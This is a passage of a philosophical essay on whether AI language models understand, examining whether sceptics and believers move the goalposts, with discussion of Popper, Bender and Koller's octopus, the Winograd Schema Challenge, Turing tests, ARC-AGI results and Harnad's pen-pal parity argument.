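Suppose a hospital is considering a model that summarises patients' notes, and the doctors want to know whether it will leave out allergies. One adviser says that it doesn't understand medicine and so will often leave them out. The hospital can test this by comparing a thousand summaries with the original notes. Another adviser says that it wouldn't understand medicine even if it never left out an allergy. He may be right, but his claim doesn't tell the doctors how many allergies it will miss. An adviser would be cheating if he warned about allergies before the test, said after a good result that his claim was never about performance, and then gave the same warning to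 the next hospital.

A conceptual sceptic can still predict failure by also assuming, as Masley's argument needed to, that things without understanding will do badly at certain tasks. But that assumption is empirical, like step 2 in the argument about stories, and if models' performance shows that it is false, the denial is no longer a reason to expect mistakes. The denial might still matter for other reasons, such as a patient wanting someone who understands her fear of surgery and not just a source of suitable sentences.

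### Whether a conceptual denial is worse for being unfalsifiable

Popper proposed falsifiability to separate science from non-science, not truth from falsehood. He thought Freud and Adler had probably seen some things correctly, although he found their theories untestable. The rule that we should take only falsifiable claims seriously is itself unfalsifiable. Believers in machine understanding also rely on claims that no experiment could refute, such as Cappelen and Dever's principle that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it. An experiment can measure how often a system answers correctly, but not whether correct answers amount to knowledge.

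No test score could refute Searle's view. This is not an objection to it, but it doesn't make the view true either. Two irrefutable philosophical theories can contradict each other, and then at most one of them is right. Popper's solution was to treat a philosophical theory as an answer to a problem, and to ask whether it solves the problem, whether it does so better than its rivals, or whether it only moves the problem somewhere else. Searle's appeal to the brain's unspecified causal powers is open to the criticism that it only moves the problem.

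Critics can also look for counterexamples. Block's conversation machine was a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, even though nobody built it. Or critics can show that a claim leads to a conclusion its defender won't accept, as when someone points out that neurons, like circuits, respond only to physical properties. If the claim is that no computer could ever do a certain thing, critics can point to an observed case of a computer doing it.

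The line between facts and definitions may not be sharp. Quine held that no statement is immune to revision, even one that seems true by definition. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, but when physicists learned to split atoms, they kept the word and dropped the idea that atoms are indivisible. People might one day give up a conceptual denial of machine understanding in the same way. They would do so because they found the word "understand" more useful without it, not because an experiment had proved it false. They would need reasons for that judgment, because people can also get used to saying something false.

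### Treating each success as a lesson about the test

The best defence of changing the standard is that people often find out what a word means to them by looking at near misses. The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, describes a seminar on whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student had friends they knew only through online text, which seems to be all that a chatbot offers. Thinking about chatbots made the student notice that if one friend travelled near the other, they would expect to meet, and it would hurt if the visitor didn't get in touch. Nobody had put this expectation into words before, but it doesn't look like an excuse invented to keep chatbots out.

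Bridewell and Isaac (2021), in *Apophatic science*, turned this idea into a research method. Apophatic theology tries to describe God by saying what God is not. Bridewell and Isaac wanted to study consciousness the same way, by building computer models that do more and more of what conscious beings do. Researchers choose a behaviour or mechanism that seems connected with consciousness and build a model that reproduces it. They then conclude that the behaviour or mechanism isn't enough for consciousness, and add another to the list. Bridewell and Isaac call this "refutation by implementation".

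One of their examples is the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees itself in a mirror and investigates a mark that someone secretly put on its forehead. Some psychologists have treated passing as a sign of self-awareness. Engineers then built machines that passed, including one that did so by mechanically proving theorems, and several of the engineers agreed that the test was too easy to show consciousness.

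Two years later, Bridewell and Isaac applied the method to AI in a series of blog posts, *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*. Researchers once treated chess and mathematical proof as hallmarks of intelligence, but computers that were hopeless at everything else came to do both by mechanical search. In 2023, a group at Microsoft announced that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence but also listed things it lacked, such as planning and working memory. Bridewell and Isaac think the group was in effect revising its definition of intelligence. They say the people who keep identifying what is missing are the ones who push the field forward.

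This is good advice to engineers, but as an argument that machines lack understanding, it assumes what it should prove. To show that an ability is not enough for understanding, we need a system that has the ability but lacks understanding. The experiment shows only that the system has the ability. Bridewell and Isaac openly say that "still not conscious" is a rule of method, not a factual finding about any model.

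Bridewell and Isaac's own example illustrates the problem. It is a small neural network that did the Stroop task, in which people respond to a word and a colour that conflict. According to Bridewell and Isaac, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene concluded that the network was conscious, because it shared information in the way his theory identifies with consciousness. They concluded from the same network that the task doesn't require consciousness. All three agreed about what the network did, so their disagreement can't have been about its performance.

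The chess example is better because there was independent evidence. People had valued chess as a sign of broad intelligence, but the chess computers could do almost nothing else. So anyone could see that skill at chess doesn't guarantee broad intelligence, without assuming that machines can't be intelligent. The same reasoning wouldn't work against a model that did well at chess and nearly everything else.

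### When the method would say yes

Bridewell and Isaac described two outcomes that would show their research programme was finished. Researchers might run out of things connected with consciousness that nobody had yet modelled, and would then need to reconsider, and perhaps abandon, the rule against calling models conscious. Or they might find something that no computer model could reproduce, which would be a reason to look for a non-computational theory of consciousness.

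Neither result is a positive verdict. Wandrey and Halina (2023), in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, objected that the method begins by taking no position on what consciousness is, and that this agnosticism "will still be there at the end". Replying to critics in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5*, Bridewell and Isaac (2023) said that even complete success would not show that consciousness is a kind of computation or refute arguments like Searle's, which they called "immune to empirical considerations". Success might only "change our intuitions".

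It isn't clear that the first sign could ever appear. Michel (2023), in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, pointed out that theories differ on what belongs on the list. For example, inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight while attending to something else, is relevant to consciousness under one theory but not under another. Bridewell and Isaac replied that anything counts if it is relevant under at least one theory. This avoids arguments about what to include, but it lets anyone with a new theory lengthen the list.

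A method like this could reach a positive verdict about understanding if its users agreed on a stopping rule beforehand. For example, to test whether a model understands contract law on an ability-based account, the rule might give sceptics two years to name something the model can't do with a contract that competent lawyers can do because they understand it. If they find nothing, the model understands contract law in that sense. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience won't accept this, because experience isn't an ability. But that person shouldn't present the method as an open-minded search for a machine that understands, because no result could change their verdict.

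### When believers make excuses

People who believe that AI systems understand can protect their view in the same way. If a model fails, they can blame the question, the instructions or a momentary slip, and say that it really does understand. After enough excuses, they believe in an understanding that no test can reveal, like the invisible gardener in Antony Flew's parable.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine an argument from failures that they call the *robustness strategy*. They begin with a tutor whose student does well on his arithmetic tests. When other teachers set the test, the student does no better than chance. The tutor now suspects that the student cheated, or memorised questions that he had used before. Applied to models, the argument is:

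1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably at any type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good reasoning, but warn that an isolated failure is rarely decisive. Linguists distinguish competence from performance. A person who knows English grammar will still garble a sentence when tired or distracted. A model may likewise have a capacity it doesn't show on a particular occasion.

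Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", which many language models got wrong. A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. They compare this to a problem with perception. A fluent speaker who never learned to read might also be unable to answer, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand strawberries or couldn't count.

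This excuse works because of the word "enough" in step 1. Being able to count is not enough for the task if the letters are hidden. The believer has therefore said what was missing, so we can supply it. If we type the word with a space between the letters, each letter will usually become a separate token, and a model that can count should get the answer right. It should also be able to count the pears in a list of fruit, which doesn't require seeing individual letters. If it still fails, hidden letters don't explain the failure, and the believer has to find a better excuse or admit that the model can't count reliably.

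The excuse that people make similar mistakes is harder to test. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models may do something similar with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. Perhaps they jumped to a familiar answer, as people do with Moses. If so, a model should be able to identify who died when asked directly, and should then recognize that its answer was impossible. If it answers that the mother died and still gives the same answer about the surgeon, the comparison with a hasty reader looks much weaker.

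It is sometimes fair to blame a model's failure on the wording of the prompt, because unclear instructions confuse people too. But someone who tries many prompts will sometimes succeed by luck. A model that only guesses at yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row right. If a researcher tries 40 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt produces five right answers is 1 − (31/32)⁴⁰, or about 72%. To show that the successful prompt revealed a real ability, the researcher should test it, unchanged, on new questions and make sure it doesn't hint at the answers.

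Grzankowski and colleagues raise two further difficulties for sceptics who argue from failures. The first is that nobody has a settled measure of how different a new question must be from an old one. If only the characters' names change, a model could rely on what it remembers. People also do better on problems of a familiar type. The second is that it's often unclear which features of a human ability are essential to it. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but few of us would say that someone who felt no discomfort had no beliefs. A sceptic can deal with both difficulties by choosing the questions and the essential features before the test, which is much more convincing than choosing them after seeing what the model got wrong.

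### Telling a legitimate revision from an ad hoc one

These examples suggest some conditions that apply equally to sceptics who drop a test after a success and to believers who excuse a failure:

1. *They have a reason apart from the unwelcome result.* The narrowness of chess computers was a reason to stop treating chess as a sign of wide intelligence. "A machine did it, so it can't take understanding" is not a reason of this kind.
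2. *They say what would count against the revised claim, and say it before the next test.* The explanation about tokens meets this condition, and "the model was having an off day" doesn't.
3. *They keep what the old claim got right.* A sceptic who correctly predicted that models would fail at some task should still be able to explain those failures after changing her mind about why they happened.
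4. *They admit it when they change the subject.* Someone who moves from abilities to experience has made a new claim, and can't keep the old claim's forecasts.

Suppose a sceptic says that a model can't summarise a novel well because it doesn't follow the plot. The model then writes an excellent summary of *Middlemarch*. She replies that its training text probably contained hundreds of summaries of *Middlemarch*, and predicts that it will confuse the characters in an unpublished novel. This revision is legitimate, because her reason would also apply to a student who had read only the study guide, and her new prediction could turn out to be false. If the model does well on the unpublished novel too, she may revise again, perhaps predicting that it will miss a narrator's lies. But a revision can meet all four conditions and still lead to a false prediction. If her predictions keep failing,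 her programme is degenerating in Lakatos's sense, even though she made each revision honestly.

There is no fixed number of failures after which the sceptic must give up. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and nobody detected the shift until 1838. Astronomers who kept the theory for those three centuries were right, and the shift had been too small for their instruments to detect. They also had support from the successes of later versions of the theory, for example when Halley used Newton's laws to predict the return of his comet. Lakatos thought that a theory is refuted only when a better one replaces it, so the sceptic's record has to be compared with the believer's. To justify keeping her view, she would need some successes of her own, such as correctly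 predicting that the next model would fail a task believers expected it to do.

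## What happened to the tests machines were expected to fail

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. He wrote that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". People have since faced the same choice over one test after another. To judge how they handled it, we need to know what they said each test would show when no machine had yet passed it.

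### Chess, pronouns and conversation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and could do more than play chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when the machine won a single game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the *New York Times*.

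Hofstadter took Shannon's second option, which was to narrow the concept of thinking, but he had a good reason. He had predicted that supreme skill at chess would come with general intelligence, and Deep Blue had the skill without the intelligence. He also didn't treat his denial that machines think as permanent. In 2022 he called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", but a year later he told an interviewer that newer language models were undermining some of his core beliefs.

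The next test came from Hector Levesque, whose book for adding numbers was a reply to Searle. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and it consists of pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

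The machine has to say what "it" refers to in a sentence. Changing one word of the sentence changes the answer, and the designers tried to choose sentences where counting which words occur together wouldn't help. They claimed that a machine that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking, in the full sense we usually reserve for people.

The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences scored more than 90%. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's designers, later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and others. They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had common sense.

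Other researchers had found evidence that supports this response. Some sentences contained clues to the answer. If a tree has crashed through my roof and I need to get "it" repaired, the word "repaired" suggests the roof. Scoring sentences one at a time also inflated the results, because a program that always answers "the trophy" gets half of the sentences above right while ignoring the difference between them. *Back to Square One* (Elazar et al., 2021) gave credit only when a model got both sentences in a pair right. Scored this way, popular models did no better than chance without extra training. So the designers were right about the models of that time, although they had been wrong about what a high score would show. Their defence doesn't apply to a later model that gets both sentences right in newly written pairs.

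Conversation is the oldest of these tests. As Millière and Buckner recall, Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Turing disagreed and predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a Turing test with 284 participants, who were undergraduates and people recruited online. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the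 actual human.

Searle and Block had rejected conversational tests decades earlier, so they had nothing to revise. Someone who had accepted Turing's test could still find good reasons in the results to think less of it, because success in a five-minute chat doesn't track understanding closely. Without the instructions about slang, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time, although it was the same model and presumably understood as much as before. They chose ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and the far more capable GPT-4o 21% of the time.

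### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a bolder claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They defined *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to communicate. They defined understanding as recovering that intention from the form. A model trained only on text receives only form, so they concluded that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, 2021).

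They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

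Bender and Koller thought the octopus would manage small talk. But suppose A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build anything. It might get away with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that, but then A would be supplying all the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear comes after A, who has only a few sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller said the octopus would give itself away here, because the task requires connecting words to real things.

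In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, a text-only model from OpenAI, a message from someone who is being chased by a bear, has only some sticks, and asks what to do. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model.

Two more of their tests were deliberately unfair. One was to train a model on Java programs without showing it what any program does, then ask it for a program's output. The other was to train a model on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then ask it about a new photograph, for example how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

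### How the predictions turned out

The prediction about arithmetic was wrong almost at once. OpenAI published GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, in May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit addition problems in OpenAI's test and 80% of the three-digit ones.

Chatbots now answer the message about the bear with practical advice. This result is harder to interpret, because many of them have also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers. They have also read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only two islanders' messages to learn from. A person who learned everything from those messages might not be much help either. The coconut catapult is the better test, provided the device is new and A asks for a specific improvement, which a stock compliment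 would not supply.

Models can also often work out what a short program prints. But the code they learn from comes with comments, tests and sample outputs, which connect programs to what they do, so this isn't the experiment Bender and Koller described. Those connections suggest that ordinary text contains more than form in their sense.

The test with photographs has had the most surprising outcome. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the lists of numbers a language model uses for words map precisely onto those a vision model uses for images, so researchers can use a word's numbers to find the right visual concept. Roughly, if "wolf" is close to "dog" and far from "teapot" in the language model, the matching images are similarly placed in the vision model. A system that has only read about wolves may therefore already have much of the structure it needs to recognise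 one. If researchers use labelled word-image pairs to align the two sets, they supply a connection that Bender and Koller excluded, though a modest number of pairs might connect a much larger vocabulary.

Bender and other colleagues replied to the general trend in 2021, in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", arguing that the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". Bender had already said the same about the coconut catapult example, so this wasn't an excuse invented after machines passed the tests. But the argument doesn't fit well with the bear example. If A supplies the meaning of "Cool idea", she can presumably also supply the meaning of good advice about sticks, and then the octopus need never be found out.

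*The Dangers of Underclaiming* points out that the thesis about meaning doesn't by itself imply anything about performance on tasks that take place entirely in language. But Bender and Koller also argued that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. That requires the further assumption that a system that can't connect words to things will fail at new requests. GPT-3 refuted that assumption for simple arithmetic by answering sums correctly, and later models have made it much less plausible for other tasks.

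### Whether the octopus means coconuts

The successes don't settle whether the octopus's word "coconut" is about coconuts. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the thought experiment on the grounds that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already know something about communicating, so it is not much like a language model. The paper concedes that a model trained only on text is confined to a textual reality, but holds that such a model could, in principle, master language much as a person does.

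According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the story works best if words or internal states can be about things only through contact with them. But words or internal states might also be about things because they share a structure with them, as a map can represent a city because its lines are arranged like the streets. The match between language and vision models is evidence that this shared structure exists. However, one structure can fit several things, which is why a list of how "left" and "right" relate to other words didn't determine which was which. A map might also fit two towns equally well, and we would need to know where it came from, or how someone used it, to say which town it showed.

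According to Millière and Buckner, the idea that a model can borrow reference from the people whose text it learned from comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names. You can refer to Aristotle because you got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. Similarly, the octopus got "coconut" from two people who eat coconuts. But Kripke added that each speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers drop this condition, since people sometimes pass words on by merely repeating them. If they are right, the octopus refers to coconuts but still can't recognise one, as seems true of somebody who has only read about them.

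So the remaining part of the thesis is a claim about what meaning is, and it applies only to systems that learn from text alone.

### Chollet's criterion and ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on any single task. He wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His criterion is for general intelligence, not understanding, but it is the most careful way of looking for machines' limits in what they can't yet do. A sceptic who uses it has to produce an actual task, and has to stop objecting when that is no longer possible.

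Chollet published the first version of his own test, ARC-AGI, in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80% in late 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, argued at the time that models' reasoning still depended on whether their training had covered the relevant knowledge.

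ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some hidden so that nobody can memorise them. In May, according to gus1365199, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the newer model's score of 7.8% "scandalous".

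Eight weeks later the gap had nearly closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what it has done. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. Later models show the same pattern in the scores that ARC Prize lists and in the standard scores reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

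| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly mattered, but it can't explain the whole score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving GPT-5.6 much the same help. Three times 7.8% is about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9%, so most of the rest probably came from the better model. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes would also play worse. The high score is therefore best credited to the model and its memory together, and anyone who says "Astra can do this" should mention the memory.

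ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. This is good evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar system of rules, the ability the sceptics had said was missing.

ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027. gus1365199 defends making new versions on the grounds that the designers state in advance what each one measures, and that machines might find it easy. That meets two of the conditions for an honest revision. But Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test invention with tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, a machine's failure won't show the gap between people and machines that Chollet's criterion requires. The designers would need to test the tasks on ordinary people first, as they did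 with the games.

### An exam that people still find easy

In July 2026, Zhang, Tao and colleagues published the kind of task Chollet's criterion requires in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Their ActiveVision exam has 85 questions of 17 types about realistic pictures. One asks how many separate areas of grassland appear in an aerial photograph, and another asks the solver to follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it. The pictures are too detailed to describe once in words and then answer from the description, so a solver has to keep looking back at them.

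Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered nine of the 85 questions correctly (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 answered three. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 question types. More reasoning helped little. When the models traced a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and when they counted objects, they missed a larger share as the number of objects grew.

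Zhang and colleagues also let models write and run their own image-processing programs. Fable 5 then reached 50.6%, but took about 14 minutes per question. In one maze, a model's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model failed to detect the error even though it had an image of the result.

The exam is small, with five questions of each type and three human participants, but a gap of 85 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The scores come from that summer's models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason not to assume that they would fail in the same way. Vision was still a weak point in November, when most of the wrong answers on Google's *Humanity's First Exam* came from misperceiving images.

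By Chollet's criterion, therefore, AGI had not arrived in July. The models' failure on ActiveVision is evidence against the claim that they understand what is in a picture, which matters to anyone who wants a model to check wiring or read scans. The failure doesn't show that they understood nothing, since someone with very poor eyesight would also fail the test and might still be able to follow a novel or a proof.

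### Experiments on moving the standard

Stories about Hofstadter or Levesque can't show how common it is to change the standard. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tried to produce the change in experiments. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes, ten that people share with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten that are distinctively human, such as humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large one on the others.

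About 800 people then read an article. Half read about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. All of them rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human, and those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect". In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they reported finding it in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all run before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

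They had also expected people to give the shared attributes lower ratings, but participants who read the AI article rated logic and language as essential as other participants did. The first form of the charge says that sceptics stop counting a task once a machine has done it, whereas these participants gave more weight to what machines lacked without giving less to what machines could do. They were also asked about being human, not about understanding, so a reader who decided that love matters more than she had thought was not judging whether a chatbot understands her.

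Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, came closer to the charge by following the same people for three years. They interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students annually from 2023. Each year the group also rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing who had written them. Eleven philosophers with doctorates wrote some of the answers, and OpenAI's models wrote the others: GPT-3.5 in the first year, then GPT-4, then GPT-4.5. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were:

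| Year | AI | Human philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI's answers scored higher on all six qualities the participants had chosen, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews the participants became firmer in denying that AI could do real philosophy. At first many were dismissive, and one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most found it a useful assistant. In 2025 they objected on principle, saying that AI had no body, no life of its own and so no real philosophical problems.

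Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, discusses the version that a workshop published in 2026. He says the philosophers may have been defensively moving the goalposts or, more charitably, AI may have made them think harder about what philosophy is. He suspects some of each. It matters which claim a participant made. High ratings for originality and depth count against the claim that AI text only splices concepts together, but the claim that philosophy must come from lived experience is about the source of the writing, which the ratings couldn't reveal. Another participant complained that AI went round in circles when he challenged its argument, and readers learn little about that from rating finished answers.

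The study is too small to show how philosophers in general behave. Meng and colleagues recruited the 16 through social media, and several were undergraduates. Their text implies 12 were left by the end, but their table suggests 14. In the 2025 version, the statistical analysis is still "ongoing", so readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.2 on originality is more than chance. Each human expert also answered one question a year for modest pay, if any, and may not have tried very hard.

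### Whether the tests were poor proxies

A sceptic can explain most of this history without any change of standard. On this view, the tests were easily measured proxies that usually go with understanding in people, and machines found ways to pass without it. Some cases provide direct evidence for this. Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-4.5 passed for human twice as often when it received instructions about slang. Faisal reports that even on ARC-AGI-2, a tiny model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a fair number of those puzzles don't require broad knowledge or general intelligence.

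It can be consistent to treat a machine's failure as important and its later success as trivial. Suppose a system that understands would pass some test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 60% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds against understanding by eight (40% divided by 5%), while a pass multiplies the odds in favour by only about 1.6. A sceptic who believed this all along can take failures seriously and give little weight to a single success. She can't dismiss a long run of successes on independent tests, since ten of them would multiply the odds by about 100.

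But a skeptic who calls a test a poor proxy for understanding has to have believed that all along. Levesque and his colleagues said beforehand that passing their test would be strong evidence of thinking, and Bender and Koller said that a system without meaning would fail. They put the chance of passing without understanding close to zero. After machines passed, these researchers could fairly raise that estimate if they found clues in the questions or a narrow method in the machine. Without such a finding, the poor-proxy explanation assumes that the machine doesn't understand. The explanation is strong for chess and the early Winograd results, but much weaker for models that learn hidden games in fewer moves than most people.

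Mathematicians have recently used the word "proxy" in a different argument that is easy to confuse with this one. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't deny that AI understands. It would be just as strong if a system understood its own proof perfectly but left mathematicians knowing that a theorem is true without seeing why.

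## Whether the same doubts would count against human understanding

People get credit for understanding on much less evidence than researchers now ask of machines. When a person works out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase, nobody checks whether the wording gave the answer away. This difference in standards may be unfair to machines, or there may be a good reason for it. A sceptic whose doubt about machines would apply equally to people has to explain why the two cases differ, drop the doubt, or extend it to everyone.

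### The polite convention and the pen-pal

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means we can be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. This is solipsism, the view that I can be sure of no mind except my own. Turing remarked that instead of arguing about this, we usually keep "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most people who agreed with Jefferson to give up the objection rather than become solipsists.

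The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought Turing had left the logic of this implicit, and spelled it out in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992). Imagine that you exchange letters with someone for a lifetime and never meet. You wouldn't doubt that your pen-pal had a mind. If a machine could write such letters, Harnad said, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine. Applied to understanding, this *parity argument* runs:

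1. You can't observe another person's understanding, so you infer it from what they do.
2. With a pen-pal you have never met, the letters are enough for this inference.
3. A machine could write letters that nobody could tell from a person's, even over a lifetime.
4. It is arbitrary to ask for more evidence from the machine, unless we know of a difference between it and the pen-pal that matters to understanding.
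5. So the machine's letters would be enough for us to infer that it understands.

Block's conversation machine could write such letters too, but once we learned that it only looks up stored replies, we would know of a relevant difference.

Harnad himself thinks an exchange of letters tests too little. A machine that only exchanges text couldn't tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter, or even that there was one. His "Total Turing Test" therefore requires a robot that can do everything people can do with objects and words. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he found it hard to imagine that anything could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered one.

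Chatbots have made a lifelong correspondence with a computer easier to imagine. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that nobody can honestly claim to be unsurprised by what ChatGPT can do. He still denies that it understands, because it has no direct contact with the things its words refer to, and because understanding a sentence feels like something and ChatGPT feels nothing. This is consistent with his demand for a robot, but harder to reconcile with his 1992 remark that if letters are enough for a person, they must be enough for a computer. If a text-only system did keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, he would have to withdraw that remark or credit the system with a mind.

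### What a shared biology adds

Searle answered the parity argument in one short paragraph. He said the problem was what he is attributing to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. "It is no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia," he wrote, meaning that we shouldn't pretend to be unsure whether minds exist. He thought the Chinese Room had already shown that a program can produce the right answers without any understanding. If he was right, we know of a relevant difference between people and computers, and a computer's right answers don't prove that it understands. But his reply then depends entirely on the Chinese Room, and won't persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply.

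Searle's remarks about animals contain a better reason for treating people and machines differently. He said that we credit dogs with mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. Other people are much more similar to us than dogs are. You know that you understand things, and other people have the same kind of brain and learned to talk in much the same way, so it would be very odd if you were the only one who understood. This is why we assume that a sleeping stranger understands some language without testing her first.

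So step 1 is too simple, because we don't rely only on what people do. Harnad says that facts about biology play no role in his judgment of a pen-pal. But he assumes that the letters come from a person, so he knows a good deal about his pen-pal's biology before he opens the first one.

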